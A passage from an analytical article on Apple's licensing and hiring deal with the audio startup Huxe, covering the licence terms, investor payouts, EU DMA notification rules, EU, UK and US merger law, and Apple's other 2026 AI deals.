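Evans reports that Apple also acquired certain patents in the Ascend.io deal, and its deal with Animato included patent applications. Reports of the Huxe entry mention no such transfer. Huxe may have kept its patents or had none.

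It also isn't publicly known how long the licence lasts, whether Apple may modify the code, or whether Apple paid once or has to keep paying, all of which would affect the licence's value.

Huxe paid other companies for its language models and voices, so it couldn't license those to Apple, and anything the founders had built at Google presumably belongs to Google. The licence therefore probably includes no major AI model and mostly covers the software Huxe wrote around the models. Apple would have to supply the models and voices itself.

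Apple probably gave up little by letting Huxe keep ownership. Another company could ask for a licence, but if Huxe's engineers have gone to Apple, that company would get a large amount of code with nobody to explain it. Huxe's owners could also sell the rights or close the company. Apple should be able to keep using what it licensed in either case, because under US law a buyer of copyrights or patents generally has to respect licences that the previous owner granted in writing.

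### Why the people may matter more than the code

Huxe's code will probably become outdated quickly. The team wrote it for models that Apple may not use, and Apple would have to rewrite much of it to fit its own systems. The staff's knowledge should stay useful for longer. They know, for example, that hardly anyone chose more than two speakers. Apple could see from the code that a programme has two hosts, but probably not that versions with more hosts had failed. A new team at Apple might spend months repeating experiments like that.

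Legally, employees can take their general skills and experience to a new job, but not their old employer's trade secrets. It's often hard to tell the two apart. If an engineer remembers that a certain kind of instruction makes AI hosts sound less stiff, that knowledge could count as either.

Apple has reason to be careful about this. In July 2026 it sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware startup io Products and two former Apple employees. Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* reports that Apple accused them of a coordinated scheme to use its confidential information to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer hardware. In October, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*, OpenAI alleged that a former employee had given Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product, and asked the judge for time to investigate and possibly file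 counterclaims. Both are allegations, but they show how hiring can lead to an expensive legal fight over what employees bring from their old jobs.

If the Huxe licence covers trade secrets, it should prevent most disputes between Apple and Huxe over methods that former Huxe engineers reuse at Apple. Nobody would have to decide whether a method was a general skill or a trade secret. So the licence could be worth paying for even if Apple never uses Huxe's code. It wouldn't protect Apple against a claim from Google about secrets from NotebookLM, although Google doesn't appear to have made one.

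All of this depends on whether anyone accepted Apple's offers. If nobody did, Apple has only a license to ageing software and must work out for itself why Huxe built it that way.

### Did Apple receive users' data?

Nothing published suggests that Apple received Huxe's user data. In its closure notice, Huxe promised to delete all user data on May 29, eleven days before Apple notified the Commission. These dates don't rule out a transfer, because the companies may have signed their agreement before the deletion, and no outside source seems to have confirmed that Huxe deleted everything on time.

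The agreement's terms suggest that Apple did not get Huxe's user data. Neither the hiring terms nor the licensing terms mention it, and a licence to a company's intellectual property wouldn't normally include its customers' emails. Google's rules for apps that read Gmail have also long restricted developers from passing on that data, and have required users' explicit consent even when a developer sells its business. Huxe's notice did not ask for that consent.

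The promise covered only data on "our systems", not any copies held by the companies whose models Huxe paid to use. That limit may matter to former users, but it has no obvious connection to Apple.

### How could Huxe's investors get paid?

Neither company has published a price, and Bergmann, writing almost a month after the first reports, still had no figure. The $4.6 million that Huxe raised is little help in estimating what Apple paid, because it reflects what investors hoped the company would become.

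A company's buyer usually pays the shareholders for their shares. Huxe's shareholders sold no shares to Apple, so money would have to reach them through Huxe. Apple would pay Huxe a licence fee, and Huxe would distribute what was left after paying its debts, closing costs and any tax. Microsoft's much larger deal with Inflection also relied on a licence fee.

Shareholders don't necessarily split the money in proportion to their shares. TechCrunch named Conviction and Genius Ventures among Huxe's backers, and venture capital firms such as Conviction normally buy preferred shares with a liquidation preference. In the standard version, investors can either take back what they put in before anyone else gets paid or give up that right and take a percentage of the total, whichever pays more.

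Investors' contracts commonly apply the liquidation preference to a sale of the company, and many treat an exclusive licence of nearly all its technology as a sale. A non-exclusive licence may not count as one. The preference would normally still apply if Huxe dissolved and paid out its remaining money, but the closure notice announced the end of the product and did not make clear whether the company would dissolve.

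In this hypothetical example, investors put in $4.6 million for 25% of Huxe, with a standard preference, and founders and staff own the other 75%. Huxe hasn't published its investors' terms, and the two fees are invented. For simplicity, the example leaves out debts, tax and closing costs. Huxe may have had some money left, so one row adds $2.3 million, half of what it raised.

| Money available | Investors receive | Founders and staff receive |
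|---|---|---|
| $3 million fee | $3 million | Nothing |
| $3 million fee and $2.3 million in unspent cash | $4.6 million | $0.7 million |
| $10 million fee | $4.6 million | $5.4 million |

If there is only a $3 million fee to share out, investors get back about 65 cents for each dollar they put in. With $10 million, they get all their money back but make no profit. They keep their preference in that case because 25% of the total would give them only $2.5 million. The 25% share would be worth more to them only if there were more than $18.4 million to share out.

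Besides the licence fee, Apple can pay the people it hires through salaries, signing bonuses and Apple shares that they receive gradually if they stay. This pay goes straight to the employees, and Huxe's investors have no claim on it.

This can set founders against their investors. Suppose Apple is willing to spend $10 million. If it pays it all as a licence fee, investors receive $4.6 million and the founders and staff receive $5.4 million, as in the table. If Apple instead pays a $3 million fee and puts $7 million into pay for the people it hires, investors receive only the $3 million. Apple may prefer the second arrangement because it gives people a reason to stay. The founders may prefer it too, although they would have to keep working at Apple to collect all the money.

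Investors have some protection. Huxe's board would normally have to approve the licence, its directors have a legal duty to the company, and venture contracts often give investors a vote on major deals. Founders who hope to raise money again have good reason to treat their backers well. But the investors' position was weak once Huxe had closed its app. If they blocked the deal and no other buyer appeared, they would be left with whatever cash remained and software that nobody was working on.

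## Why did an EU filing reveal the deal, and did any regulator have to approve it?

The Huxe deal came to light because Article 14 of the DMA requires gatekeepers to report even very small acquisitions to the Commission. The rule does not require the Commission's approval, and no regulator appears to have had to approve this deal. Huxe was almost certainly too small for a compulsory merger review in the EU or the United States, even if Apple had bought the whole company.

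Article 14 applies only to gatekeepers. There were seven at the end of 2025: Apple, the five companies that the Commission designated with it in 2023, and the travel company Booking. Spotify isn't a gatekeeper, so if it had hired Huxe's team instead, it wouldn't have had to report the deal, and the deal might never have become public.

A gatekeeper must report any intended concentration (in EU merger law, a lasting change in who controls a business) if the target provides digital services or enables data collection. Huxe's app did both. The duty applies even if the deal is too small for a merger review. The gatekeeper must report the deal after concluding the agreement and before carrying it out.

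Apple must give the Commission the companies' EU and worldwide turnover, their fields of activity, the EU countries concerned, the nature of the deal, the reasons for it, and its value or an estimate. So the Commission should have at least a rough price for the Huxe deal and Apple's stated reasons for it.

The public gets only a non-confidential summary. According to the European Commission's online answers to common questions, it covers the companies' names, what they do, and the nature and rationale of the deal. That list doesn't include the price. Press reports of the Huxe entry repeat only the hiring and licensing terms, without the rationale.

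Article 14 does not let the Commission refuse a deal. It sets no waiting period and leads to no decision, so under the DMA Apple could have begun hiring on June 10. Another part of the DMA lets the Commission temporarily ban a gatekeeper from certain acquisitions, but only after finding that it has systematically breached the DMA's main obligations. That finding requires at least three non-compliance decisions within eight years. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), which covers its DMA work in 2025, describes one such decision against Apple, over its App Store rules.

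The Commission collects the information mainly to keep track of gatekeepers, including checking whether they still qualify for that status. According to a post on a Wolters Kluwer law blog, Article 14 was not primarily meant to catch "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a young rival to get rid of it. But the Commission must also pass the information to national competition authorities, which can use it to ask for a merger review.

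### More notices, mostly about AI

Gatekeepers sent the Commission 3 notices in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 36 in 2025, according to its annual report. The 2023 figure is low partly because the Commission did not designate the first gatekeepers until that September. New designations are a less likely explanation for the rise from 16 to 36, since Booking was the only company added in between.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), published with its first review of the DMA, reports that the vast majority of the acquisitions in 2025 focused on AI.

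Before the DMA, the Commission heard about few of these purchases. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Reinforcing EU merger control against the risks of acquisitions by big tech* counts nearly 700 small companies that platforms now covered by the DMA have bought since 2000. The platforms notified the Commission of only 19 attempted acquisitions, because the other targets' sales were too low for EU merger rules to apply.

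Several notices in both 2024 and 2025 concerned acqui-hires. The annual report's examples are Amazon's deal with Pixwise and Google's deals with Upollo, Logic and Rhythm, and HTC. The deal with HTC, a Taiwanese company, looked a lot like Apple's with Huxe, though it was much larger. Google announced in January 2025 that it would pay HTC $250 million, hire some of its headset engineers and receive a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property.

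But some of the 55 notices may not describe concentrations. According to the staff document, gatekeepers sent several as a precaution, including some for acqui-hires of small companies, although they didn't think the deals counted. The Commission encourages this when there is doubt. Gatekeepers also have a good reason to do it, because the DMA allows fines of up to 1% of worldwide turnover for failing to supply the information. For Apple, the maximum would be roughly $4 billion, while a notice costs very little. Some of the growth in 2025 may therefore come from companies reporting deals that they wouldn't have reported before.

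### Is June 9 the date of the agreement?

The Commission's annual report states that the published summaries give the date of notification. June 9 is therefore the day Apple notified the Commission, as Rechsteiner says, and nothing in the entry supports Bergmann's claim that it was the day of the agreement.

Article 14 calls for the information after the companies conclude their agreement, so Apple and Huxe should have had a deal by June 9. Apple could have signed that morning or several weeks earlier, because the article sets no number of days for sending the notice. It only requires the gatekeeper to send it before starting to carry out the deal.

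If the companies only began talking after Huxe's closure notice, they may have had fewer than nineteen days to reach an agreement. The date in the database also doesn't rule out that they signed before Huxe notified its users.

### The four-month wait

The first press reports on the Huxe deal appeared exactly four months after Apple's notice. The dates for Animato and invrs.io are less precise, because MacRumors' *Apple Taps Virtual Avatar Firm Animato's Expertise and Intellectual Property* (2026) and *EU Reveals Apple Made a Tiny Acquisition Last Year* (2026) give only the month of Apple's filing.

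| Deal | Apple notified the Commission | Press reports appeared |
|---|---|---|
| invrs.io | October 2025 | February 25, 2026 |
| Animato | January 2026 | May 19, 2026 |
| Huxe | June 9, 2026 | October 9, 2026 |

The Commission aims to publish each summary on a rolling basis, no earlier than four months after it receives the information, which explains the timing. According to the staff document, the delay is meant to protect companies' business secrets. A startup's customers, staff and competitors might act differently if they learned of a deal before the companies had finished it.

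October 9 was therefore the earliest day the Commission would normally have published the Huxe entry, and the first articles appeared that day.

The DMA only requires the Commission to publish a list once a year, so the Commission publishes sooner than it has to. But its database is still always at least four months behind. Evans reported Apple's deal with Ascend.io on October 30, which suggests that Apple had notified the Commission by the end of June. In early December 2026, any deal that Apple notified after early August would normally not be in the database yet.

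### When does hiring a team count as a merger?

Whether a hiring and licensing deal can avoid EU merger review, as Scott suggested, depends partly on whether it is a concentration. EU merger law defines that term broadly to include gaining control of all or part of a business by buying shares or assets, by contract or by any other means.

Hiring people doesn't normally count as a concentration, the kind of deal EU merger rules cover, because employees are free to change jobs. A licence often doesn't count either. The Commission's guidance on its merger powers treats a licence without other assets as a concentration only if it is exclusive, at least within some territory, and transfers the related sales to the company receiving it. Apple's licence from Huxe would fail that test by itself. Deals that combine hiring with a licence are harder to judge, because the hiring company may get nearly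 everything that made the startup a competitor.

The main precedent is Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection, which had a consumer chatbot called Pi. Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff and took a non-exclusive licence. Inflection remained a separate company and turned to selling AI to businesses.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in September 2024 that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, even though Microsoft had bought no shares. The test in UK law is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and an enterprise can be just part of a company's activities. The CMA found that Microsoft had received the team, its know-how and the right to use Inflection's technology, which together amounted to at least part of Inflection's business.

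The CMA cleared the deal after its initial investigation. Pi had few users in the UK, and the CMA did not think Inflection had been putting much competitive pressure on Microsoft or other chatbot makers.

The European Commission similarly considered the deal a concentration, because the agreements gave Microsoft everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in the market. But Inflection's sales were far below the EU's thresholds for an automatic review, so the Commission could review the deal only if EU countries asked it to. Seven did, but they withdrew their requests that September after a court ruling in another case, and the Commission closed the matter without deciding whether the deal harmed competition.

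Two months later, Germany's competition authority also took the view that such a deal could count as a merger, but it couldn't review this one because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

So a company can't avoid European merger law simply by not buying the startup's shares. All three authorities considered the substance of the Microsoft deal, not just its legal form, but none of them stopped it.

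It is unclear whether the Huxe deal was also a concentration. The agreement covers the two things that mattered in the Inflection case, and Huxe had little else of use to Apple. But Inflection was still running Pi when Microsoft hired its team, while Huxe had shut down its only app before Apple filed its notice, and it is difficult to take over a company's position in a market it has already left. The case for calling the deal a concentration would also be weaker if Apple could hire only two or three of a larger team.

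According to the Commission's annual report, acqui-hires need a case-by-case analysis. Apple may have sent the notice because it thought the Huxe deal was legally a concentration, or only to be safe. The press reports don't indicate which, so the database entry doesn't prove that the deal was one.

### Could an EU country have asked for a review?

Even if the deal counted as a merger, the European Commission could not have reviewed it automatically, because Huxe gave its app away and would not have had the required sales. The main EU test requires at least two of the companies to have sales of more than €250 million each in the EU, and an alternative test lowers this to €100 million.

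National rules probably didn't cover the deal either. Most EU countries also use turnover to decide which deals need review. Germany and Austria use the price of some deals instead, but only above €400 million and €200 million respectively, and Huxe had raised $4.6 million in total.

That leaves Article 22 of the EU merger regulation, which lets a country refer a deal to the Commission. According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, the DMA's drafters intended Article 14 to work with Article 22. Gatekeepers would report their small deals, national authorities would look through them, and the Commission would review any that seemed harmful.

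From 2021 the Commission encouraged countries to refer deals to it even if their own laws gave them no power to review those deals. It used this approach when Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, was buying Grail, a developer of cancer tests that had no sales in the EU. The Commission accepted France's request to review the purchase and later prohibited it.

Illumina appealed, and in September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept a referral from a country that lacked the power to review the deal itself. This ruling led the seven countries to withdraw their requests about Inflection. It also made Article 14 much less effective, because most of the small deals that gatekeepers report fall below national thresholds too.

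Some countries can still get around this because their laws let them "call in" a deal below the usual thresholds. Italy's competition authority, for example, can demand a notification within six months of a deal's completion if the companies have worldwide sales above €5 billion and it sees a risk to competition in Italy. Apple easily meets the sales test. Italy used this power in 2024 on the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software startup, and then referred the deal to the Commission, which cleared it.

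Nvidia has challenged that referral in court. The law firm Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the court held a hearing in March and that a judgment was expected later in 2026. If Nvidia wins, even call-in powers may not be enough for the European Commission to review a small deal.

A country could in theory have referred the Huxe deal to the Commission, but it's hard to see why any would have. Its authority would have needed to find a risk to competition in that country from the loss of an app that had already closed and whose iPhone version had worked only in English. Countries also normally have only 15 working days to make a referral after they learn about a deal or receive a notification. National authorities hear about Article 14 notices from the Commission, so that period may have run out long before the public knew about Huxe. No referral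 request seems to have become public.

In April 2026 the European Commission published draft merger guidelines that may not help Apple. They include what Goodwin describes as an "innovation shield", under which purchases of startups and small research companies would in principle raise no competition concerns if they met certain conditions. Gatekeepers such as Apple would not qualify. The draft also covers harm to workers for the first time, such as lower pay when a merger leaves fewer employers competing for the same skills. That could matter for acqui-hires of large specialist teams, but Huxe's staff would be a tiny part of the market for AI engineers.

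### What about the UK?

Companies generally don't have to report mergers in the UK, but the CMA can investigate unreported ones. Apple, however, must report certain purchases before completing them because the CMA gave it "strategic market status" for its mobile platforms in October 2025. The duty covers shares or voting rights worth at least £25 million in companies connected to the UK. Apple bought no shares in Huxe, and the price was probably much lower than £25 million.

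The CMA could still look at the deal, as it did with Microsoft's Inflection deal. It normally has four months to begin an in-depth investigation, counted from the deal's completion or from when the main facts became public, whichever is later, so the deadline for Huxe could be early February 2027. But the CMA would need to show that the deal brought part of Huxe's business under Apple's control and that Huxe had a sufficient connection to the UK. It has little obvious reason to try, since it cleared Microsoft's deal and Inflection was a much bigger startup.

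### The American rules

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to report large deals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice before completing them, then wait while the agencies decide whether to investigate. As Lindsay, Stilson and colleagues (2026) explain, the act covers purchases of voting shares, assets and interests in businesses that are not corporations. The main reporting threshold has been $133.9 million since February 17, 2026, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026).

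Goodwin concludes that many hiring and licensing deals don't have to be reported, because job offers and a non-exclusive licence fit none of the three categories. Even very large deals can go unreported. In a deal worth $20 billion, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a startup that designs AI chips, and hired its leaders without triggering a merger filing. PYMNTS reports that Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, became Nvidia's chief software architect.

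FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was looking closely at acqui-hires and might issue guidance. According to Mintz (2026), he also said that no single rule could determine when such a deal becomes an acquisition that companies must report.

In March, a senior FTC official went further and argued that these deals clearly amount to buying assets (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). Companies that don't file could therefore be breaking the law, according to Kowarski (2026) in *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns*.

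The law is less clear than those remarks suggest. Also in March, the FTC and the Department of Justice asked the public for advice on their filing rules. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes a rise in unreported deals that leave a company in existence but no longer able to compete. It asks whether the current rules "adequately capture" acqui-hires and licensing agreements, and raises the possibility of changing them. The agencies therefore seem unsure whether their rules already cover these deals.

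Comments closed on May 26. As of July, Goodwin had found no US enforcement action over a deal of this kind, and the FTC doesn't appear to have published a new rule or guidance since. Companies still face some risk from completed deals, and WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) advised clients to prepare for questions about whether they should have reported them.

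Even if the FTC treated every acqui-hire as a purchase of assets, the Huxe deal would not have required a filing unless its value reached the $133.9 million threshold. That would have been a surprisingly high price, about 29 times all the money Huxe had raised, for a company that had already closed its only app.

The agencies can challenge smaller deals too. The Clayton Act, the main US merger law, bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, whatever their price. But the agencies would have to persuade a court that Apple had acquired assets within the meaning of the law and that the deal had harmed competition. The harm would be very hard to prove because Google, Amazon and Spotify are all working on similar products.

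So the structure can help a company with a multibillion-dollar deal avoid a US filing, but with Huxe Apple had no filing to avoid.

### Should regulators look harder at small deals?

People who want more scrutiny worry mostly about what happens to the startup. Once its founders and engineers have left, it may still exist legally but is unlikely to compete with anyone. In February 2026 several US senators told the FTC and the Department of Justice that these deals were "de facto mergers". FTC commissioner Mark Meador has raised a different concern, that companies may hire talented people mainly to keep them from rivals.

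Fridman (2026), writing in the University of Chicago Law Review, argues that regulators can address reverse acqui-hires under existing law by making clear that they are purchases of assets. One argument is that US agencies already consider intangible assets when they review some intellectual property licences under the HSR Act and when they order a company to sell part of its business. It would be odd to count know-how and technology as part of a business in those sales but not when Microsoft or Google pays for them.

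This argument is strong for the largest deals but helps less with small ones, because changing the definition of an asset doesn't change the $133.9 million threshold. The worry about small deals is their number. Each purchase may be harmless, but a platform that absorbs dozens of young companies could remove the one that would have grown into a serious competitor, and nobody can tell in advance which one that is. Article 14 suits this problem fairly well because it places little burden on companies and lets officials and researchers see a pattern that no single deal would reveal.

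One argument for leaving small deals alone is that they can salvage something from a failed startup, which Torys notes is how acqui-hires began. Staff find work together, investors recover some of their money, and software that would have sat unused may end up in a product. Founders and investors may also be more willing to take risks if they expect to get something back from a failure. A long review could destroy much of this value, because a startup that is running out of money can't pay its engineers while it waits, and they can take other jobs.

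Lawyers' fees for a filing also hardly matter in a $20 billion deal but could use up a good part of a $3 million one. ICLE, an Oregon research centre that applies economics to law, had urged the FTC to scale back an earlier plan to demand more information from merging companies, and cited that advice in its reply to the 2026 request. According to Goodwin, Ferguson attributed the popularity of these deals partly to the previous administration's hostility to ordinary acquisitions. If he is right, stricter rules could just lead companies to write more inventive contracts.

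Merger law in both the EU and the US already lets companies argue that a merger does no harm because the target would have left the market anyway. They have to show, among other things, that the target was in serious financial trouble and that no buyer less damaging to competition was available. The argument is hard to win, since almost any founder can claim that the company was about to fail.

Neither company has explained why Huxe closed, so it isn't clear whether the startup was failing in this sense. If Apple's offer led the founders to give up the app, the deal removed a small competitor, but if they had already decided to stop, it probably saved some of what they had built. To determine which happened, a regulator would need to know when the talks began, and Article 14 doesn't require Apple to disclose that.

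Even on the less favourable reading, the deal would do little harm, because Huxe has a modest following and its rivals are large. A short public notice seems about the right amount of regulation for a deal like this.

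## How does the deal compare with Apple's other AI deals?

The Huxe deal was one of at least eleven Apple deals that became public between January and early December 2026. Mendes called it "at least the fourth" AI-related deal Apple had disclosed that year, and Bergmann repeated the number in November. Neither lists all four. Mendes's article links "fourth" to a May article about Animato that contains no count of Apple's 2026 deals. Bergmann names only two others, Q.ai and Kuzu.

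The number is about right, but it depends on what counts as AI and on whether a deal is counted in the year Apple made it or the year it became public.

### Which deals could count?

Seven of the eleven have some claim to be AI deals.

| Company | Technology | Agreed or notified | Public | What Apple got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q.ai | Reading facial movements and silent communication | By January 2026 | January 29, 2026 | The whole company, reportedly for close to $2 billion |
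| Kuzu | Graph database | Completed October 2025 | February 11, 2026 | The whole company |
| invrs.io | AI-guided design of optical parts | Notified October 2025 | February 25, 2026 | Its only employee and certain assets |
| Animato | Avatars for video chats and tutoring | Notified January 2026 | May 19, 2026 | Right to hire certain staff, non-exclusive licence, patent applications |
| Huxe | Personalised audio | Notified June 9, 2026 | October 9, 2026 | Right to offer certain staff jobs, non-exclusive licence |
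| Samplab | AI audio editing | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 | An acqui-hire, not a full purchase |
| Ascend.io | Data automation with AI agents | June 30, 2026 | October 30, 2026 | Right to hire certain staff, non-exclusive licence, certain patents |

The Q.ai purchase is the only one of these deals with a reported price. The figure came from the Financial Times, not Apple, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Buys Israeli AI Startup That Interprets Facial Movements* (2026). At that price, Q.ai would be Apple's second-biggest acquisition, after the $3 billion purchase of the headphone brand Beats in 2014. The price is also more than 400 times the total Huxe raised. Apple confirmed the Q.ai purchase to Reuters, so it would have become public even without the EU's database.

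The Samplab and Ascend.io deals became public after Mendes wrote about Huxe. *Apple übernimmt nächstes KI-Startup*, an article on the German site MacTechNews, groups them with Huxe as three acqui-hires that Apple made in June. Bergmann (2026), in *Datenanalyse*, cites AppleInsider for the claim that Apple had completed the Ascend.io deal by June 30. That date is exactly four months before the entry appeared, so it is more likely the day Apple notified the Commission. The June 9 date for Huxe involves the same mix-up.

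### Was Huxe the fourth?

Kuzu is the hardest company to classify. It makes a graph database, which stores information as a network of linked facts. An AI assistant could use one to work out how a person, a message and a meeting are connected, but so could many programs that don't use AI. MacRumors called Kuzu a graph database company, while Bergmann counted Apple's deal with it as an AI deal.

There is also some doubt about whether invrs.io counts as an AI deal, because the company used AI only as a tool for designing better optical parts. Martin Schubert founded it in 2023 to advance AI-guided design, starting with optics for headsets and data centres, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Next Acquisition Revealed* (2026).

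The next table shows how much these choices matter. Its last column leaves out Kuzu and invrs.io because both deals date from October 2025.

| What counts as AI | Public by October 9, including Huxe | Public by early December | Agreed or notified in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI for speech, sound, faces or avatars | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Any company built around AI, including invrs.io and Ascend.io | 4 | 6 | 5 |
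| The same, plus Kuzu | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Mendes was counting disclosures, so "at least the fourth" is correct unless AI is defined quite strictly. Huxe was fourth if only one of invrs.io and Kuzu counts as AI, and fifth if both do.

Huxe was probably the third AI deal Apple made in 2026, after Q.ai and Animato. It could have been the fourth, because Samplab may have come earlier in June. Animato's place is also slightly uncertain, because Apple notified the Commission of that deal in January and might have signed it before the new year. The 2026 totals will probably grow, because the Commission publishes deals after a four-month delay.

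Judging by MacRumors' descriptions, the other four deals have little to do with AI. Apple bought Color.io, a tool for adjusting the colours in photos and films, and hired the one person behind it. It acquired certain assets and hiring rights from the maker of Play, an app for designing other apps, and made a similar deal with SigScalr, whose software helps companies search their computer logs. It also bought PlasmaSolve, a materials science company.

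### How similar are the terms?

Huxe's terms are closest to those of Animato and Ascend.io, but its agreement covers the least of the three because it seems to include no patents or patent applications.

The startups were also in a similar position to Huxe. Animato's best-known app, Call Annie, gave ChatGPT an animated face so that people could talk to it as if on a video call. The app's website says it has been discontinued, and MacRumors found that both of Animato's App Store listings were gone. Evans reported that Ascend.io's site says it is winding down to prepare for "our next great adventure". Huxe's farewell was also about moving on to new things, and neither message mentions Apple.

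Apple already knew some of the founders in its other AI deals. Animato's founder, Francesco Rossi, had worked at Apple for seven years. Aviad Maizels, a co-founder of Q.ai, had helped create the startup that Apple bought a decade earlier to develop Face ID, the iPhone's face recognition. Huxe's three founders came from Google, so Apple may have known less about how they worked.

Hiring the invrs.io team was almost the same as acquiring the company, because Schubert was its whole staff. The company developed open-source tools for photonics research, but others could already use those, so Apple probably wanted mostly Schubert.

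Apple bought Q.ai outright but used hiring and licensing deals for much smaller startups. *Apple strikes talent and IP deal with virtual avatar startup Animato* (Mendes, 2026) notes that such deals have become more common as regulators pay closer attention to full acquisitions. That may be true of the industry, but it doesn't explain Apple's choices very well, because the Q.ai purchase was the deal most likely to interest a regulator.

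A simpler explanation is that Apple buys a company outright when it wants all of it. In 2025 it agreed to buy all the shares of IC Mask Design, an Irish firm that lays out circuits for chips. *Apple acquires Irish chip firm IC Mask Design* (MacDailyNews, 2025) repeats the firm's claim to have worked with more than 250 technology companies since 2002. A business like that has customers and a working organisation worth keeping together, and by June Huxe had neither.

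### Is this new?

Apple was making deals like this before 2026. Three became public in May 2025, including the one with the AI company Pointable. Boyce (2025) described the other two in *Apple reports deals with TrueMeeting, WhyLabs to EU regulators*. Apple acquired assets and staff from TrueMeeting, which made digital avatars for meetings, and arranged to hire employees of WhyLabs, which monitored AI systems.

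Mendes compares Animato's terms with those for TrueMeeting and WhyLabs, and adds two more startups, Prompt AI and Mayday Labs. So the Huxe agreement follows a model that Apple had used several times, though the details vary. The WhyLabs deal, as Boyce describes it, covered only hiring, while TrueMeeting handed over technology, intellectual property and physical assets.

Apple's AI deals may have become more frequent. By Comte's count, Apple made six AI-related acquisitions in the seventeen months up to the Pointable report, or about one every three months. In 2026, using the middle definition in the table above, six became public in just over eleven months, or about one every two months. The two counts may define AI differently, though, so the increase may not be real.

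Apple bought more AI companies from 2016 to 2020 than any other company, ahead of Accenture, Google, Microsoft and Facebook, according to GlobalData research reported by MacRumors. In 2020 it bought Scout FM, an app that worked a bit like radio, generating podcast stations on different topics. Huxe's live stations were a more advanced version of the same idea.

### What Apple's leaders have said

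Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive until 2026, sometimes disclosed more about acquisitions than Apple does in its standard statement. At a shareholder meeting in February 2021, he said Apple had bought about 100 companies in six years, or one every three to four weeks.

On an earnings call in July 2025, investors wanted to know whether Apple would use acquisitions to solve its problems with AI. Cook said Apple had acquired around seven companies so far that year, not all of them focused on AI. He was open to acquisitions of any size that would speed up Apple's plans. The purchase of Q.ai six months later showed that Apple was willing to make a large one. The Huxe deal is more like the small, frequent deals Cook described in 2021.

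John Ternus, who succeeded Cook, doesn't seem to have set out his own approach. The one relevant change under him is a new head of acquisitions. On October 8, the day before the Huxe news, MacRumors' *Apple Has a New M&A Chief as Ternus Reshuffles Leadership* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Steve Smith, an Apple veteran, would take over the role from Adrian Perica. The acquisitions team also handles partnerships, such as the one that added ChatGPT to Siri. The change can't explain the Huxe deal, which Apple had agreed to by June.

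### Is Apple following a plan?

Bergmann writes that Apple has been deliberately buying know-how for months, sometimes for billions and sometimes quietly, and calls this a shopping tour meant to close its gap in AI. ip fray's *Apple's acqui-hire deal with AI avatar startup Animato includes patent applications* also describes a broader pattern, but mainly in how the deals are structured. A similar structure is weaker evidence of a plan, since the same lawyers could use the same kind of contract for unrelated teams.

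Apple had reason to recruit AI staff because it had been losing them. MacDailyNews' *Latest blow to Apple* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in January that at least four more AI researchers and a senior Siri executive had left in recent weeks. heise online's *Avatars and Augmented Reality* says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had lured people away with better offers, although by May the situation had been calmer for a few months.

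However, Huxe's staff would be an odd replacement for those researchers, who trained models, because Huxe's staff built a product around models rented from other companies. That experience may still suit Apple well now that Siri AI runs on Google's Gemini models.

The subjects of the deals are better evidence for Bergmann's view. TrueMeeting and Animato both made avatars, and Apple reached those deals about a year apart. Q.ai, Huxe and Samplab all worked on audio in some form, and all three deals became public within ten months, so it would be a bit of a coincidence if nobody at Apple had connected them. Still, the three did quite different things. Q.ai's technology helps a device understand someone who isn't speaking aloud, Huxe's wrote and presented programmes, and Samplab's edited recordings.

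Other deals suggest that separate Apple teams are buying technology for separate products. AppleInsider's *Apple Vision Pro Personas may be improved with Apple's new acquisition* links Animato to the realistic avatars on Apple's headset, and says that earlier purchases may help with Apple Creator Studio. MacRumors thought Schubert's work could be useful in developing the headset further. Ascend.io isn't obviously meant for a customer product, since it deals with company data management, according to AppleInsider's *AI data handling firm Ascend.io acquired by Apple* (2026). These are guesses by outsiders, but they are hard to fit into any single plan more specific than using more AI.

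Apple doesn't seem to be on a buying spree overall either. Eleven deals in about 48 weeks is one every four to five weeks, slightly slower than the rate Cook gave in 2021, before the DMA existed. The comparison is rough because the eleven are only those the press picked up, and Cook's total would have included companies outside the digital sector, which Apple doesn't have to report to the Commission. But if Apple had suddenly started buying far more startups, the number ought to be higher.

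Outsiders can now see more of Apple's small deals. Before the DMA, small purchases became public late and more or less by luck. MacRumors reported, for example, that Apple had bought Camerai, an Israeli photography startup, around a year and a half before a newspaper found out. Apple's hiring of one optics engineer from invrs.io would probably never have made the news back then. Evans likewise says the public knows about the Ascend.io deal only because of the EU's rules.

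Boyce (2026) reports in *Rise in Big Tech deal submissions shows prevalence of AI transactions* that the Commission saw a large share of AI companies across all the gatekeepers' notices for 2025, not just Apple's. Because so many young software companies now work on AI, a company that buys startups at its usual rate will end up buying many AI startups.

Apple has steadily bought AI skills since long before anyone accused it of falling behind, and most of its recent deals look like small hires for particular teams. Huxe is probably one of these. The audio deals are the most likely exception, and the case that they are part of a plan would be stronger if staff from Q.ai, Huxe and Samplab joined the same group at Apple. That could take a while to become clear because, as heise online notes, an acquisition can take years to lead to a product, and some of the people leave as soon as their contracts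 allow.

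## What might Apple do with Huxe's people and technology?

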